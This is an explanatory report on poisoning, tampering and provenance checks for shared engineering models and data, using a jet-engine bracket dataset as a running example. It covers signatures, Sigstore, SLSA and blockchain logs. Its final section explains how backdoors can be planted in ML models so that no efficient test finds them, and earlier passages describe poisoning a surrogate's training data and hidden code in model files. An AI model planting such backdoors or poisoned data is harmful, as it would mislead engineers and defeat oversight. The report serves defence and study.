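# Poisoning, tampering and provenance in shared engineering models and data

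## What engineering organisations share and how it can be corrupted

Digital engineering uses digital models and their underlying data, in place of drawings and written reports, to develop, test and maintain products. Organisations that work this way share design files, simulation results, datasets and trained machine-learning models. An artefact is any digital file or set of files that one party makes and another relies on, and the party relying on it is a downstream user. Downstream users seldom repeat the work behind an artefact, so they inherit any accidental or deliberate faults introduced before they received it.

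The largest customer to adopt the practice is the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. Its *DoD Instruction 5000.97 Digital Engineering* (2023) requires digital engineering in every weapon programme begun after December 2023, unless the official in charge grants an exception. Two terms in the instruction are used throughout the field. A digital thread is the set of linked records that connects a product's requirements, designs, analyses, manufacture and service. The National Academies' *Digital Transformation in the Department of the Air Force* (2025) describes its purpose as tracing data and decisions across a system's whole life. A digital twin is a set of models that represents one physical system and takes in data from that system while it operates.

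### One bracket, from requirement to service

In 2013 General Electric and GrabCAD, a website where engineers share designs, held an open contest to design a lifting bracket for a jet engine. Research groups have reused the entries ever since, so what happened to the designs after the contest is unusually well documented.

Requirements are the first thing to be shared. The customer issues them as a specification and a permitted volume of space, and the designers rely on both. *SimJEB* (Whalen, Beyene and Mueller, 2021) describes a contest to design the lightest bracket that a 3D printer could make, with four bolt holes and one loaded hole in fixed positions. Under four different loads, the peak stress had to stay below the yield stress of a titanium alloy, the point at which the metal begins to deform permanently. *DeepJEB++* (Yoo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures on which every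 later stage depends: 35.6 kilonewtons vertically, 37.8 horizontally, 42.3 diagonally and a twisting moment of 565 newton-metres, against a yield stress of 903 megapascals.

The designer passes the design file to an analyst, who turns the shape into a simulation model by dividing it into small tetrahedra, fixing the bolt holes, applying the loads and solving for the displacement and stress at each point. Whalen and colleagues collected 635 design files from the contest site in 2020. Their rules for choosing among duplicates covered eleven file extensions, some native to one design program and some neutral formats meant for exchange. After cleaning, 514 usable shapes remained; 411 of them could be divided into acceptable tetrahedra, and 381 produced results. Whoever approves a design relies on the simulation results, and so does anyone who later trains a model on them.

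Simulation is slow, so engineers train surrogate models, which learn from past simulations to predict the result for a new shape. The 381 examples are few for that purpose. Hong, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *DeepJEB*, generated synthetic brackets to enlarge the set to 2,138 designs. *Point-DeepONet* (2024) kept the synthetic shapes but replaced the linear simulation results with nonlinear ones. Two more surrogates were built from that release. *ArGEnT* (2026) was trained and evaluated on 3,000 cases, and the surrogate in *Architecture-Aware Mixed Precision for Replica-Exchange Training of Geometry-Aware Neural Operators* (2026) was trained on 5,052. The data behind the 5,052 cases held stresses and displacements but not the original solver input files, so nobody working from that data alone could rerun the original analysis to check a value. Engineers share a surrogate as a file of numerical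 weights plus the code to run them. A designer who uses it to sort through hundreds of candidate shapes relies on the contest, the cleaning, the synthetic generator and the second simulation, probably without having seen any of them.

The public bracket datasets hold shapes and simulation results but no manufacturing data. In a production programme, the design model would next go to a manufacturer, where software slices the shape into layers and writes the path of the printer's laser, and a second program directs the machining of the holes. The machine operator relies on those instructions. The finished part comes with inspection results and a build record, which the customer relies on when accepting it. Some programmes keep such records for individual parts. Officials of the US Air Force's Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile programme told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit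 office of Congress, that their digital thread retains manufacturing data for every part with a serial number (*Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, 2026). Once the bracket is in service, load and inspection data go back to the maintainers and into the twin, and may end up in the requirements for the bracket's successor.

### Models as the record of authority

When a contractor and customer disagree about what a part should be, one document or file has to settle the matter. That used to be a signed drawing. In *Emerging Needs and Considerations for Digital Engineering Software Tools*, published by the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), a US trade body, engineers from Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and other member companies describe a "shift to models as the record of authority". This is partly because software can generate machining programs and automated tests directly from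 a model, whereas a document drawn from the model takes time to make and leaves people unsure which of the two is right. Contracts also encourage the shift, since the 2023 instruction directs programme managers to demand models and datasets as deliverables. *Digital Engineering Governance* (Laskey, Farinacci and Diaz, 2021) describes how a project freezes a set of models as a baseline at a milestone such as a design review, and may then produce contract deliverables from that baseline.

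Practice is well behind this. The Department of War's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2026) calls digital models "predominant and central" to how programmes do engineering. But of the 48 weapon programmes that GAO examined in 2026, only seven had or planned a digital thread that met GAO's leading practices, and only four had or planned a full digital twin. Many of these programmes began before the 2023 instruction and are exempt from it.

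Where a model serves as the record, a corrupted model is worse than a corrupted copy of a drawing, because the design, the factory program and the acceptance test may all derive from it. All three would then agree with each other, so comparing them would not reveal the fault. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) recommends that government testers use digital twins and digital threads built by the design contractor. This should speed up testing but could make it less independent, because testers would inherit any faults in the contractor's model that physical measurements did not reveal.

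The manufacturer is in an even weaker position. It often receives a build-to-print model, which, as AIA explains, contains enough to make the part but none of the design intent or analysis behind it. A shop that receives a model of a bracket with a thinned rib cannot tell whether the rib was thinned to save weight or to sabotage the part. According to the same paper, many of the methods companies use to send such files cannot detect tampering.

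### Poisoning, tampering, malicious code and honest error

Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Suppose the supplier of a bracket dataset lowers the recorded stress for every shape with a thin web beside the loaded hole. A surrogate trained on that dataset will rate such brackets as safe, even though nobody has tampered with the surrogate itself.

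Tampering is an unauthorised change to an artefact after someone has made it. For example, a bracket with a true peak stress of 950 megapascals fails a limit of 903. Stress in a linear analysis is proportional to load, so an intruder who cuts the vertical load in the solver file from 35.6 to 32.0 kilonewtons lowers the computed peak stress to about 855 megapascals, and the bracket passes. The definitions of tampering and poisoning overlap when someone alters a finished dataset before another party trains a model on it, because the change to the file is tampering and its effect on the model is poisoning.

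Malicious code in a file attacks the computer, even if the engineering content is faultless. Some formats for trained models can include code that runs when the user loads the file. A surrogate model of a bracket in such a format could predict stress accurately while the hidden code copies the company's other designs to someone outside the company.

Honest mistakes can also corrupt shared data. Whalen and colleagues used software to infer each contest file's unit of length from the size of the part's bounding box. A wrong inference would have rescaled the bracket and made its calculated stresses wrong. Errors of interpretation are subtler. In the test set of *Architecture-Aware Mixed Precision for Replica-Exchange Training of Geometry-Aware Neural Operators*, 98.2% of the bracket shapes also occur in the training set under a different load. The paper discloses this and warns that its accuracy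 figures do not measure performance on unseen shapes. A user who copies those figures without the warning will trust the surrogate too much.

Results alone may not reveal which of the four has occurred. *Towards digital engineering* (Huang, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2020) lists malicious attack alongside faults in equipment, software, networks and people as ways shared models go wrong. The bracket data give some idea of how much results can differ without tampering, and so how large a change an attacker might conceal. Yoo and colleagues solved 289 of the original contest brackets again and compared the displacements with the published ones. The median R², which is 1 when two sets of values match perfectly, was between 0.88 and 0.94, depending on the load case. They attribute the differences to a coarser mesh and a different assumption about the bolts. Their model clamps the bolt holes completely,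 whereas the original let them rotate about the bolt's axis.

The comparison can also miss errors in the load. Yoo and colleagues could not be sure of the exact load behind each published result, so they varied its size and direction until the two solutions fitted best. That was a sensible way to test the solver, but the fit would compensate for the ten per cent cut in load described above, leaving R² unchanged. Only someone who inspected the fitted load would notice. Mass was much easier to check, with a median error of 0.06% against the original design files.

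### Integrity, authenticity, provenance and correctness

Four properties matter when a downstream user decides whether to rely on an artefact. Integrity means that the artefact has not changed since a stated moment. Authenticity means that it comes from its stated source. Provenance is the record of where it came from, what was done to it, by whom and with what inputs. Correctness means that its content is right for its stated purpose, for example that a bracket carries its intended loads or that a predicted stress is close to the real one. Hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file, and digital signatures can help verify integrity and authenticity, but they do not test correctness.

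An artefact can have any one of the four and lack the rest, as these invented cases show.

| Property present | The bracket artefact | Why the other three are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | A stress-result file, unchanged since it reached a shared drive | An impostor uploaded it in the analysis firm's name, kept no record of how it was made, and used the wrong load |
| Authenticity | A design file that did come from the designer named on it | A conversion program later dropped the rounded corners that kept the stress down, and no record mentions the conversion |
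| Provenance | A dataset with a complete and truthful history | The history shows that the named supplier did not compile it, that someone altered it after release, and that the simulations used a tenth of the required load |
| Correctness | A design from an old disk that passes both simulation and a physical load test | The name on it is false, someone reshaped it after release, and no history survives |

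In the wider literature, "integrity" can mean more than it does here. Huang and colleagues borrow a definition of scientific computing integrity from work for the US Department of Energy, under which data have integrity when people understand their process, provenance and correctness. That is a reasonable goal, but the definition combines several things that need different checks.

Provenance is also a matter of degree. Laskey and colleagues want governance rules to specify which provenance information a model must carry, such as its change history and current state, so that users can judge what is authoritative for their purpose. Even careful published work leaves gaps. Yoo and colleagues expanded 380 seed brackets into 15,360 simulated designs, but their paper describes the 380 in one place as a subset of the 381 contest brackets and in another as disjoint from them. The subset reading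 is almost certainly right, since the paper also names the contest collection as the source of the seeds, but a user checking whether the validation brackets were independent of the seeds would have to work that out.

### Where an attacker can stand

An attacker's options depend on their position in the supply chain. A malicious data supplier does not need to break into anything, because the supplier decides what the dataset contains before anyone hashes or signs it. A poisoned dataset can therefore arrive intact, from its true author, and with a plausible history. However, the supplier usually cannot control how the recipient trains the model or what other data go into it.

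An insider has legitimate access to the design or simulation system, so the system will accept, log and perhaps sign the insider's changes like any other user's. *Security Attacks and Solutions for Digital Twins* (Suhail, Jurdak and Hussain, 2022) points to a similar weakness in industrial control, where controllers generally check that new code is well formed but not whether a change from an authorised engineering workstation is mistaken or malicious.

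File converters get less attention than they deserve. A converter may be a plug-in, an online service or a subcontractor that translates a native design file into a neutral one. Even a faithful conversion changes the file's hash, so the recipient cannot use the original's hash to check whether the converter also moved a hole by a millimetre.

On a public site, the holder of an account can replace the file that everyone downloads. The holder may be the original author, someone who has stolen the author's password, or a stranger who registered a similar name. Users who automatically fetch the latest version receive the replacement without choosing to.

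The remaining place an attacker can tamper with an artefact is inside the recipient's own network, after it has passed any checks on arrival. Suhail and colleagues describe an intruder who moves through a company's systems and alters sensor readings or simulation parameters at random intervals, keeping each false value close to the real one. They analyse what attackers could do but do not measure how often it would work. They also note that companies may archive a retired twin and use its data to design the next product, so a false value could remain in use after the system it described is gone. The sender can do little to help because, as AIA observes, a company that passes a model to a supplier can no longer see it and cannot audit its use without laborious cooperation.

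### Kinds of evidence

Very different kinds of evidence are available on how much damage each position allows and how much a given protection prevents. A mathematical proof covers every attack or defence that satisfies its assumptions, but real files and attackers may not satisfy them. In a controlled experiment, researchers plant the corruption themselves, so they can measure how often it succeeds or escapes notice, but only for the models, data and attacks they chose. Tests of security tools are limited in the same way, because a tool that catches every known trick may miss a new one.

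Studies of public repositories can count how many files use a risky format or carry a signature, but not how many are malicious and unrecognised. Incident reports establish that an attack happened outside the laboratory, but they give no reliable rate because victims often miss attacks or keep quiet about them. Surveys record what engineers say they do, and official guidance records what an authority wants them to do. GAO counted only seven digital threads among 48 programmes, based on what programme offices reported, which suggests that guidance does not reliably describe practice.

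## What signatures and provenance records can prove

Cryptographic checks treat a file as a string of bytes, so the same software can verify a bracket design, a dataset or a trained model. Provenance records add statements about how the file was made, and those statements are only as reliable as the people and machines that sign them.

### Hashes, signatures and manifests

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, such as 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) says that a secure hash function must make it difficult to find an input that produces a given hash, and difficult to find two inputs that produce the same hash. Without the second property, an attacker could prepare two bracket designs with the same hash, submit the sound one for approval and later swap in the weak one.

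A hash alone is useful only if the recipient got it from a safe source, because an intruder who can replace a design file on a server can usually replace the hash posted beside it. A digital signature addresses this with two keys, a private one that the signer keeps secret and a public one that the signer publishes. The signer's software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. The recipient's software then hashes the received file and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches that hash. The check fails if even one bit of the file has changed.

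The hard part is then managing the keys. Sigstore's *Overview*, which introduces an open-source signing project, lists the usual problems: recipients need to know who owns a key, signers must not lose it or let anyone steal it, and after a theft everyone needs to know to reject the old key and accept a new one.

An engineering release usually contains several files. For the bracket, these might be the design file, the solver input, the stress results and the weights of a surrogate. If the signer signed each file separately, an attacker could pair this month's results with last month's design file, and every signature would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing a manifest instead. The signer hashes every file, lists the hashes in a fixed layout and signs the list. The recipient verifies the signature, hashes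 the files on disk and compares each result with its entry in the list. Separate hashes also let software process large files in parallel, and someone who needs only the surrogate can check only its files.

A manifest protects only the files it lists. If someone adds a file to the release, every listed hash still matches, so the recipient also has to check for extra files. IBM's *Signature verification*, a guide to checking its signed models, tells users to first make sure that their copy has no added, missing or modified files.

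The Coalition for Secure AI explains that a signature rules out tampering only between signing and verification. An insider can alter a model after training and before signing, and an intruder can alter it after the recipient has checked it. The coalition therefore advises producers to sign as soon as the file exists and users to verify just before loading it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes that training software sign each model automatically as it saves it. Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry to verify models and datasets while they load into a graphics processor's memory, which would detect changes an intruder had made to the files in the recipient's own storage.

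### Sigstore

Sigstore replaces the long-lived private key with a login. It has the backing of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for the security of open-source software. Signing takes five steps:

1. Sigstore's software on the signer's computer creates a new pair of keys.
2. The signer logs in to an account with an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which issues a token naming the account. An automated process can use an identity of its own.
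3. The software sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token, issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to the account, and records the certificate in a public log.
4. The software signs the artefact's hash and discards the private key.
5. It sends the hash, signature and certificate to Rekor, a second public log, which returns a signed record of the time.

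The recipient's software then confirms that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the signature matches the file, and that Rekor recorded the signature while the certificate was valid. It also confirms that the certificate names the expected account. The recipient has to supply that account, because a check that accepted any account would also accept the attacker's. IBM, for example, instructs users to require one particular IBM email address.

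Rekor stores its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. Changing any entry changes that final hash. To prove that the log contains an entry, Rekor supplies the neighbouring hash at each level on the path to the top, about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries.

According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a valid signature shows that the signer logged in with the stated identity at the stated time. It does not show that the signer should have had access to the account or signed the file, or that the file is any good.

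Even this limited claim requires the recipient to trust several parties. Whoever controls Fulcio can issue certificates in anyone's name. Whoever controls an identity provider can sign as any of its users, and anyone who steals an account can sign whatever that account may sign. An attacker who controls Rekor can make an expired certificate look valid by changing the time. A set of root keys sits above all these services. Different organisations hold the keys offline and can use them to withdraw trust from a compromised service. Sigstore recommends that any change require signatures from several of the keys, for example three of five.

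The public logs make many of these attacks visible, but someone has to keep checking them. A company whose account has been stolen will find unfamiliar signatures in its name if it monitors the log. This is an advantage over a conventional private key, which a thief can use without leaving any public trace.

### Signed statements about models, steps and builds

The Coalition for Secure AI divides signed claims into three kinds. An integrity claim states that a model has a particular hash. A provenance claim states that someone made it by a given process from given inputs. A property claim states something else about the model, such as its score on a benchmark. All three end with the words "as attested by identity A".

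An OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) signature makes the first kind of claim. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that contains a manifest of the whole model and a signature over it. Signers can use Sigstore, company certificates, self-signed certificates or bare keys. The signature is therefore a claim that the holder of a certain key or account signed this set of files under these names. The verifier must trust the parties described above if the signer used Sigstore, the company's certificate authority if the signer used a company certificate, or whoever delivered the public key if the signer used a bare key.

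Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the software that implements the specification, stores the manifest as pairs of file path and hash. It treats a model as a directory of files, so the same code could sign a folder of stress results, though the signed statement would still describe them as a model. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), a podcast interview, the working group's lead, Mihai Maruseac, says that version 2 is planned to support datasets properly and to keep many claims in one file, such as that model B is a quantized copy of model A. The current format allows one statement per file, so a model with a long history would need tens of files. The group's first idea for version 2 was a document with one signed statement per line, but someone could delete an unfavourable line without invalidating the others, and a user would not know it was missing.

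OMS takes its statement format from in-toto, a framework for recording the steps in a software supply chain. An in-toto attestation is a signed claim about an artefact identified by its hash. The signature shows that the signer made that claim about those exact bytes. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) describes another part of in-toto, the layout, in which a project owner lists the expected steps and who may perform each. A layout for the bracket might require an analyst to divide the shape into tetrahedra, a particular computer cluster to run the solver, and a lead engineer to approve the results. Passing the check shows that authorised parties signed for each step. The verifier must still trust the project owner and everyone the layout authorises, since an authorised analyst can enter the wrong load.

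Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, sets out what a provenance record should contain and how hard it should be to forge. It recommends in-toto attestations for the purpose. SLSA defines a build as any process that turns input artefacts into output artefacts, a definition that a solver run or a training run also fits. Version 1.2 grades builds as follows:

| Level | What the record claims | Whom or what the verifier must trust |
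|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Everyone involved |
| Build L1 | The producer's platform recorded who built the artefact, how, and from which main inputs | The producer, since the record may be unsigned and is trivial to forge |
| Build L2 | A hosted platform made and signed that record | The platform's operator and its users, because a user may still be able to interfere with the build |
| Build L3 | The same, on a platform that separates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the user's own build steps | The platform's operator and the strength of its defences |

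(McCann mentions a fourth level, which appeared in an early draft and has since been dropped.)

Even at Build L3, SLSA does not address a producer who intends to cause harm, and it does not rate an artefact's inputs. A surrogate trained on a Build L3 platform keeps that rating even if its training data came from an anonymous upload with no record. The platform's list of inputs is best-effort and may be incomplete. SLSA's *Current activities* describes a separate track for dependencies, which was still a draft in 2026. A user also has to know what the record should contain. For example, a truthful record that the solver used a file with a certain hash is useful only to someone who knows which solver file it should have used.

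A bill of materials covers more of the inputs but usually offers weaker proof. It records its author's claim that a product contains or derives from the listed components, and the verifier must trust the author to be honest and to have left nothing out. CycloneDX 1.7, published by the standards body Ecma International, covers machine-learning models as well as software and hardware. An example in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* describes a text-to-speech model, names the earlier model it was developed from, and refers to its training data. SPDX 3.0.1 (2024), the other main format, also covers models and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes how its authors added 36 fields to SPDX for this purpose.

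A bill of materials would help the designers described earlier, who have not seen what went into the bracket surrogate they rely on. But Sharif, in a draft specification for the Internet Engineering Task Force, objects that CycloneDX and SPDX record a model's ancestry without cryptographic proof. The objection is fair for the list itself, but a producer can sign the list with Sigstore like any other file, and SLSA provenance can show which tool generated it. Recipients would then know who made the list, but not whether it was complete.

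### What follows from a valid signature

The limits of a signature follow from the way verification works. The argument has four premises:

1. Verification uses the file, the signature and the public key. If it succeeds, and nobody has broken the underlying mathematics, then someone with the use of the private key signed exactly these bytes.
2. Whether a file is harmful depends on what happens when someone uses it. Verification neither runs the file nor examines its meaning, so it succeeds equally well for a sound model and for one with a backdoor.
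3. The data and software from which someone made the file play no part in the calculation. A surrogate trained on poisoned stresses can carry as valid a signature as one trained on correct stresses.
4. Copying a file leaves its bytes unchanged. Its signature is therefore the same whether it came from the author, a mirror site or a stranger's memory stick.

A valid signature shows that a key holder approved the file's bytes. It does not show that the file is harmless, that its inputs were clean, or which route it took. *Security model and considerations*, part of the documentation for PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, likewise explains that an attestation identifies a package's source but leaves users to decide whether to trust that source.

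Attackers have exploited the fact that approved software can still be harmful. In the SolarWinds attack, they inserted malicious code while the company was building updates to its Orion software, and the company's own signature then helped the updates to spread. About 18,000 organisations downloaded them, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026). In another attack, someone gradually won the trust of the volunteers behind xz-utils, a widely used compression library, and gained the right to change its code. McCann cites this case as proof that signing does not protect users when an attacker has manipulated the people who hold the key.

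The route a file takes matters when two sources offer different files under the same name. Suppose a company keeps a private software package on its own server, and an attacker publishes a package with the same name and a higher version number on a public server. An installer that searches both may choose the attacker's. McCann reports that the researcher Alex Birsan used this method successfully against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations. McCann proposes that each server sign what it distributes and that users specify which server may supply which names. This design assumes that the attacker cannot break into the company's server or steal its keys. It probably helps most where users would otherwise accept a package from any publisher, because users who already require the right publisher's signature would reject the substitute.

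Signatures may still discourage wrongdoing even though they do not detect it. The Coalition for Secure AI argues that if a signed claim turns out to be false, users know whose claims to stop believing. The risk of losing users' trust should influence an established supplier, but it will matter much less to a thief using someone else's account or to a supplier who needs to deceive a customer only once.

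Signed provenance is another reply to the third premise. It helps by putting the inputs on record, but it doesn't overcome the premise, because the record is itself a statement that somebody signed, and it can correctly list a poisoned input. The user can also examine that input's provenance, and the provenance of its own inputs, but the chain has to end somewhere. In SLSA it ends at files that people wrote or reviewed directly. For a bracket dataset it would end at a choice of loads, a measurement or a contest entry, and there is no earlier record to check those against.

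The coalition also overstates the protection when it says that signing completely eliminates the risk of a distributor altering a model. If every user checks for the right signer, a distributor cannot alter a signed model unnoticed. But the distributor can still supply an older version with a valid signature after the producer has replaced it to fix a fault. Preventing this requires a trustworthy record of which version is current.

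### Signed engineering data

Research on signing engineering files began years before OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in 2025. In 2016 Hedberg, Krima and Camelio published a paper on embedding certificates in 3D product models. A related toolkit from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) embeds signatures in common formats including STEP for part shapes, G-code for machine instructions, 3D PDF for drawings and the Quality Information Framework for inspection results. NIST's *Trustworthiness and Traceability of Supply Chain Data*, a March 2021 project page, explains that the embedded certificates can also state restrictions on use. A bracket's shape, machining program and inspection report could therefore each carry a signature from the party responsible, and a machine shop could refuse a program that nobody had approved for production.

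The signatures are stored inside the files, so an investigator who wants the history of a part has to collect and open every file. NIST found this inefficient where many partners exchange data, and proposed recording the exchanges on a blockchain instead. In later NIST work on following bad data after it has spread, *Towards model-based integration specifications to secure the extended enterprise* (Krima, Toussaint and Barnard Feeney, 2020) argues for tracing individual fields as well as whole files. Companies that connect their systems already write mappings that specify which field in one system feeds which field in another. If someone tampers with the bracket's wall thickness in the design database, an investigator could use those mappings to find the purchasing record and the inspection plan that received the altered value. Krima and colleagues compare ways of writing such mappings to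 shorten the time it takes to find and contain a corrupted value once someone suspects it, so the method complements signatures.

Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering work for the US nuclear weapons programme, set itself a harder problem: to verify a computer-aided design (CAD) model wherever it turns up, and to show who changed it and why. Suknot, Cheung and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Operational Solutions for MBE Assurance*, propose to keep the design files in an ordinary database and a chain of hashes on a blockchain. If H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, the entries for three versions of a file are:

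h₁ = H(version 1)
h₂ = H(version 2 ‖ h₁)
h₃ = H(version 3 ‖ h₂)

Altering version 1 changes h₁, and therefore h₂ and h₃, so anyone who kept a copy of h₃ can detect the alteration.

This protects the record of past versions, but it does not stop an authorised engineer from submitting a sabotaged version 4, which would join the chain as properly as any other. Suknot and colleagues recognised this and planned a second defence. They hypothesised that models have a normal "pattern of life", so software could flag unusual changes even by someone with full access. In March 2021 they had a draft design and were still preparing the data and simulated attacks to test it, so their presentation suggests the approach is plausible but does not show that it works.

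Digital twins complicate provenance because they take in measurements continuously. A signature can show that a sensor reading has not changed since the sensor sent it, but the sensor may have been wrong. *SEAL-DT* (Varlamis, Zindros and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps separate records of what physically happened, what sensors observed, what the twin accepted as valid, what action followed, and what evidence supports a conclusion. For instance, a sensor might report a device that the twin then rejects, and the records should preserve both facts. Simulations of five scenarios, including connected vehicles and an industrial control system, show that the records can be kept consistent and the results reproduced. They do not measure how well the method would expose an attacker who keeps each false reading close to the true value, like the one Suhail and colleagues describe.

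### Signing a model that nobody can see whole

A systems-engineering model is more like a database of requirements, components and connections than a PDF, which shows the signer everything the signature covers. Engineers view the model through diagrams that each show only part of it. *A Technical Approach to the Digital Signature of MBSE Models* (2024), a conference presentation on model-based systems engineering (MBSE), describes the problem this creates. If engineers sign a diagram, the signature isn't firmly tied to the underlying data, which can change while the diagram stays the same. If they sign the full data as text, the signature covers everything, but few people could read the text well enough to know what they were approving.

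The presentation describes a prototype add-on that signs the data and displays the result on the diagrams. It works with Cameo Systems Modeler, a widely used program for such models. The signer selects an element, such as the package that describes the bracket. The add-on converts that element and everything inside it into a string of text, hashes the string with SHA-256, signs the hash, and marks every diagram in the package as signed. In tests it detected changes to deeply nested elements in every model tried, but the researchers had not yet explored how it would perform on large models. An engineer can also sign a subsystem, and a manager can then sign the larger system that contains it.

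Gorospe and Dubicki (2024), in *Understanding the Digital Signature of Model-Based Systems Engineering (MBSE) Models*, report that the same prototype can raise false alarms. Cameo sometimes changes certain attributes by itself when a user reopens a project, and verification then fails although nobody has edited the model. Engineers who see frequent false alarms will learn to ignore all alarms, including real ones. The add-on also has to leave some attributes out of the hash, such as an element's full name, which changes when someone moves the element to another part of the model. These omissions make the signature more practical, but an attacker could alter the omitted attributes undetected.

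The prototype is better at detecting changes than at ensuring that signers know what they are approving. The signature covers data that the signer may never have displayed, so a signer can approve an error without seeing it. It also covers only the contents of the selected element. If the bracket package refers to a load defined in a different package, changing that load would presumably leave the bracket's signature valid. A careful organisation would sign at a level high enough to include such values, and would ask reviewers to work from a list of everything that had changed since the last signature.

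### What a blockchain adds to a signed log

Both Rekor and Sandia's proposed blockchain use linked hashes to make old entries hard to alter. They differ mainly in who controls the record. One operator runs Rekor, and could in principle remove entries or show different versions of the log to different users. Outside monitors compare what they see and report discrepancies, which exposes such tampering after it happens. Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions* names Purdue University as one such monitor. With a blockchain, several organisations each hold a copy and must agree on every new entry, which is meant to prevent any one of them from rewriting the history.

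That benefit depends on the participants being independent. Suknot and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need more malicious insiders than there are honest users. But if one company owns every computer in the network, a single administrator may control enough of them to succeed. A log can be made less dependent on its operator. Sigstore's developers point out that a signer can post to several logs, and Sigstore plans to have independent witnesses confirm that the newest version of Rekor only adds entries.

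A blockchain preserves an entry whether or not it is true. If an analyst records the hash of a wrong stress result, every participant will keep that hash. Participants still need keys and certificates to show who submitted what. In designs like Sandia's, where the files stay in an ordinary database, the chain can reveal that someone has altered a file but cannot restore it. For a single company, or for a customer whose suppliers accept its authority, a signed log with outside monitors seems to provide nearly everything a blockchain would. A blockchain is easier to justify when rival companies need one shared record and none of them will let another run it.

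### The bracket under attack

Suppose the analyst's company releases the bracket's design file, solver input and stress results under a signed manifest. The true peak stress is 950 megapascals, above the limit of 903. The solver and the file converter both run on platforms that meet SLSA's Build L3 and sign a record of each tool's input and output files. The customer can also re-derive an artefact by rebuilding it from its declared inputs and checking that the result is identical. The table shows which check would catch each of five changes.

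| Change | Signed manifest | Platform's record | Re-derivation | What else would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before signing: an intruder cuts the vertical load from 35.6 to 32.0 kilonewtons before the solver runs | Misses | Misses | Misses | Comparing the load with the customer's specification |
| Before signing: an intruder edits the stress in the results file after the solver runs | Misses | Catches | Catches | An independent analysis |
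| After signing: an intruder thins a web in the design file | Catches | Catches | Catches | Comparing the shape with the designer's copy |
| During conversion: an operator moves a hole by a millimetre in the converted file, then signs it | Misses | Catches | Catches | Comparing the two shapes |
| During conversion: a fault in the converter moves the hole | Misses | Misses | Misses | Comparing the two shapes |

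The platform accurately records the solver file it received even if the file contains a false load, and re-derivation repeats the calculation with that load. Both checks would catch the false load only if the customer already held the hash of an approved solver file and noticed that the hashes differed. Otherwise, someone has to open the file and check the load. The edited result is easier to catch because the platform signed the hash of the original output before the intruder reached it.

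An intruder who thins the web after the analyst signs the model might also try to replace the signature. If the customer requires the analyst's signature, one from the intruder's own account fails. An intruder who has stolen the analyst's account can produce a signature that passes, though the analyst's company could find it in a public log. If the intruder replaces the model with an older signed release that had a thinner web, that release's signature is still valid, and only a version check would reveal the substitution.

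Conversion changes a file's hash, so the original signature cannot cover the converted file, and the converter or its operator has to sign again. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, which applies a provenance standard for digital media to models and datasets, suggests naming the original file as an ingredient of the new one. For lossless compression, this is nearly as good as the original signature, because a recipient can unpack the file and confirm that the contents match the original. Translation between CAD formats seldom allows such an exact test. Re-deriving the converted file to compare hashes is also difficult, because a STEP file normally records its creation time. Two untampered conversions of the same file will therefore have different hashes unless the software sets that field to a constant value or ignores it.

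The remaining option is to compare the two shapes and accept differences below an agreed tolerance. That works for a bracket, since measuring it would reveal a misplaced hole. A quantized surrogate is harder to check, because nearly every weight differs slightly from the original and no tolerance on the weights guarantees similar predictions. A user can compare the two models' predictions on test shapes, but this would not reveal a backdoor unless one of those shapes contained its trigger.

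## Mathematical results on poisoned data and hidden backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Theorists have studied whether a user who does not know the trigger can find the backdoor, or can get reliable answers without finding it. An attacker who trains the whole model can, for some kinds of model, hide a backdoor from every practical test, but if the attacker contributes only a few training samples, the user can calculate an upper limit on the harm.

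### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing a few insignificant digits. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

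A client who can only submit inputs and read the outputs is easier to fool than one who can inspect the weights. The trainer can fool the first kind of client by adding a small circuit that reads every input as a message followed by a digital signature. Ordinary inputs do not contain a valid signature, so the original model answers them. When the signature is valid, the circuit replaces the model's answer with one the trainer chose. With a bracket surrogate, the trainer could shift a shape's coordinates by less than the manufacturing tolerance, so that their last digits formed a valid signature, and the surrogate would report a low stress. To find such an input by testing, the client would have to forge a signature.

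This construction works with any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A client who reads the weights might notice the extra circuit, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to disguise, but still could not find a triggered input without the key. Further training may not remove the backdoor either, because they prove that a trainer can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that its outputs stay the same and gradient descent, the standard training method, no longer changes its weights.

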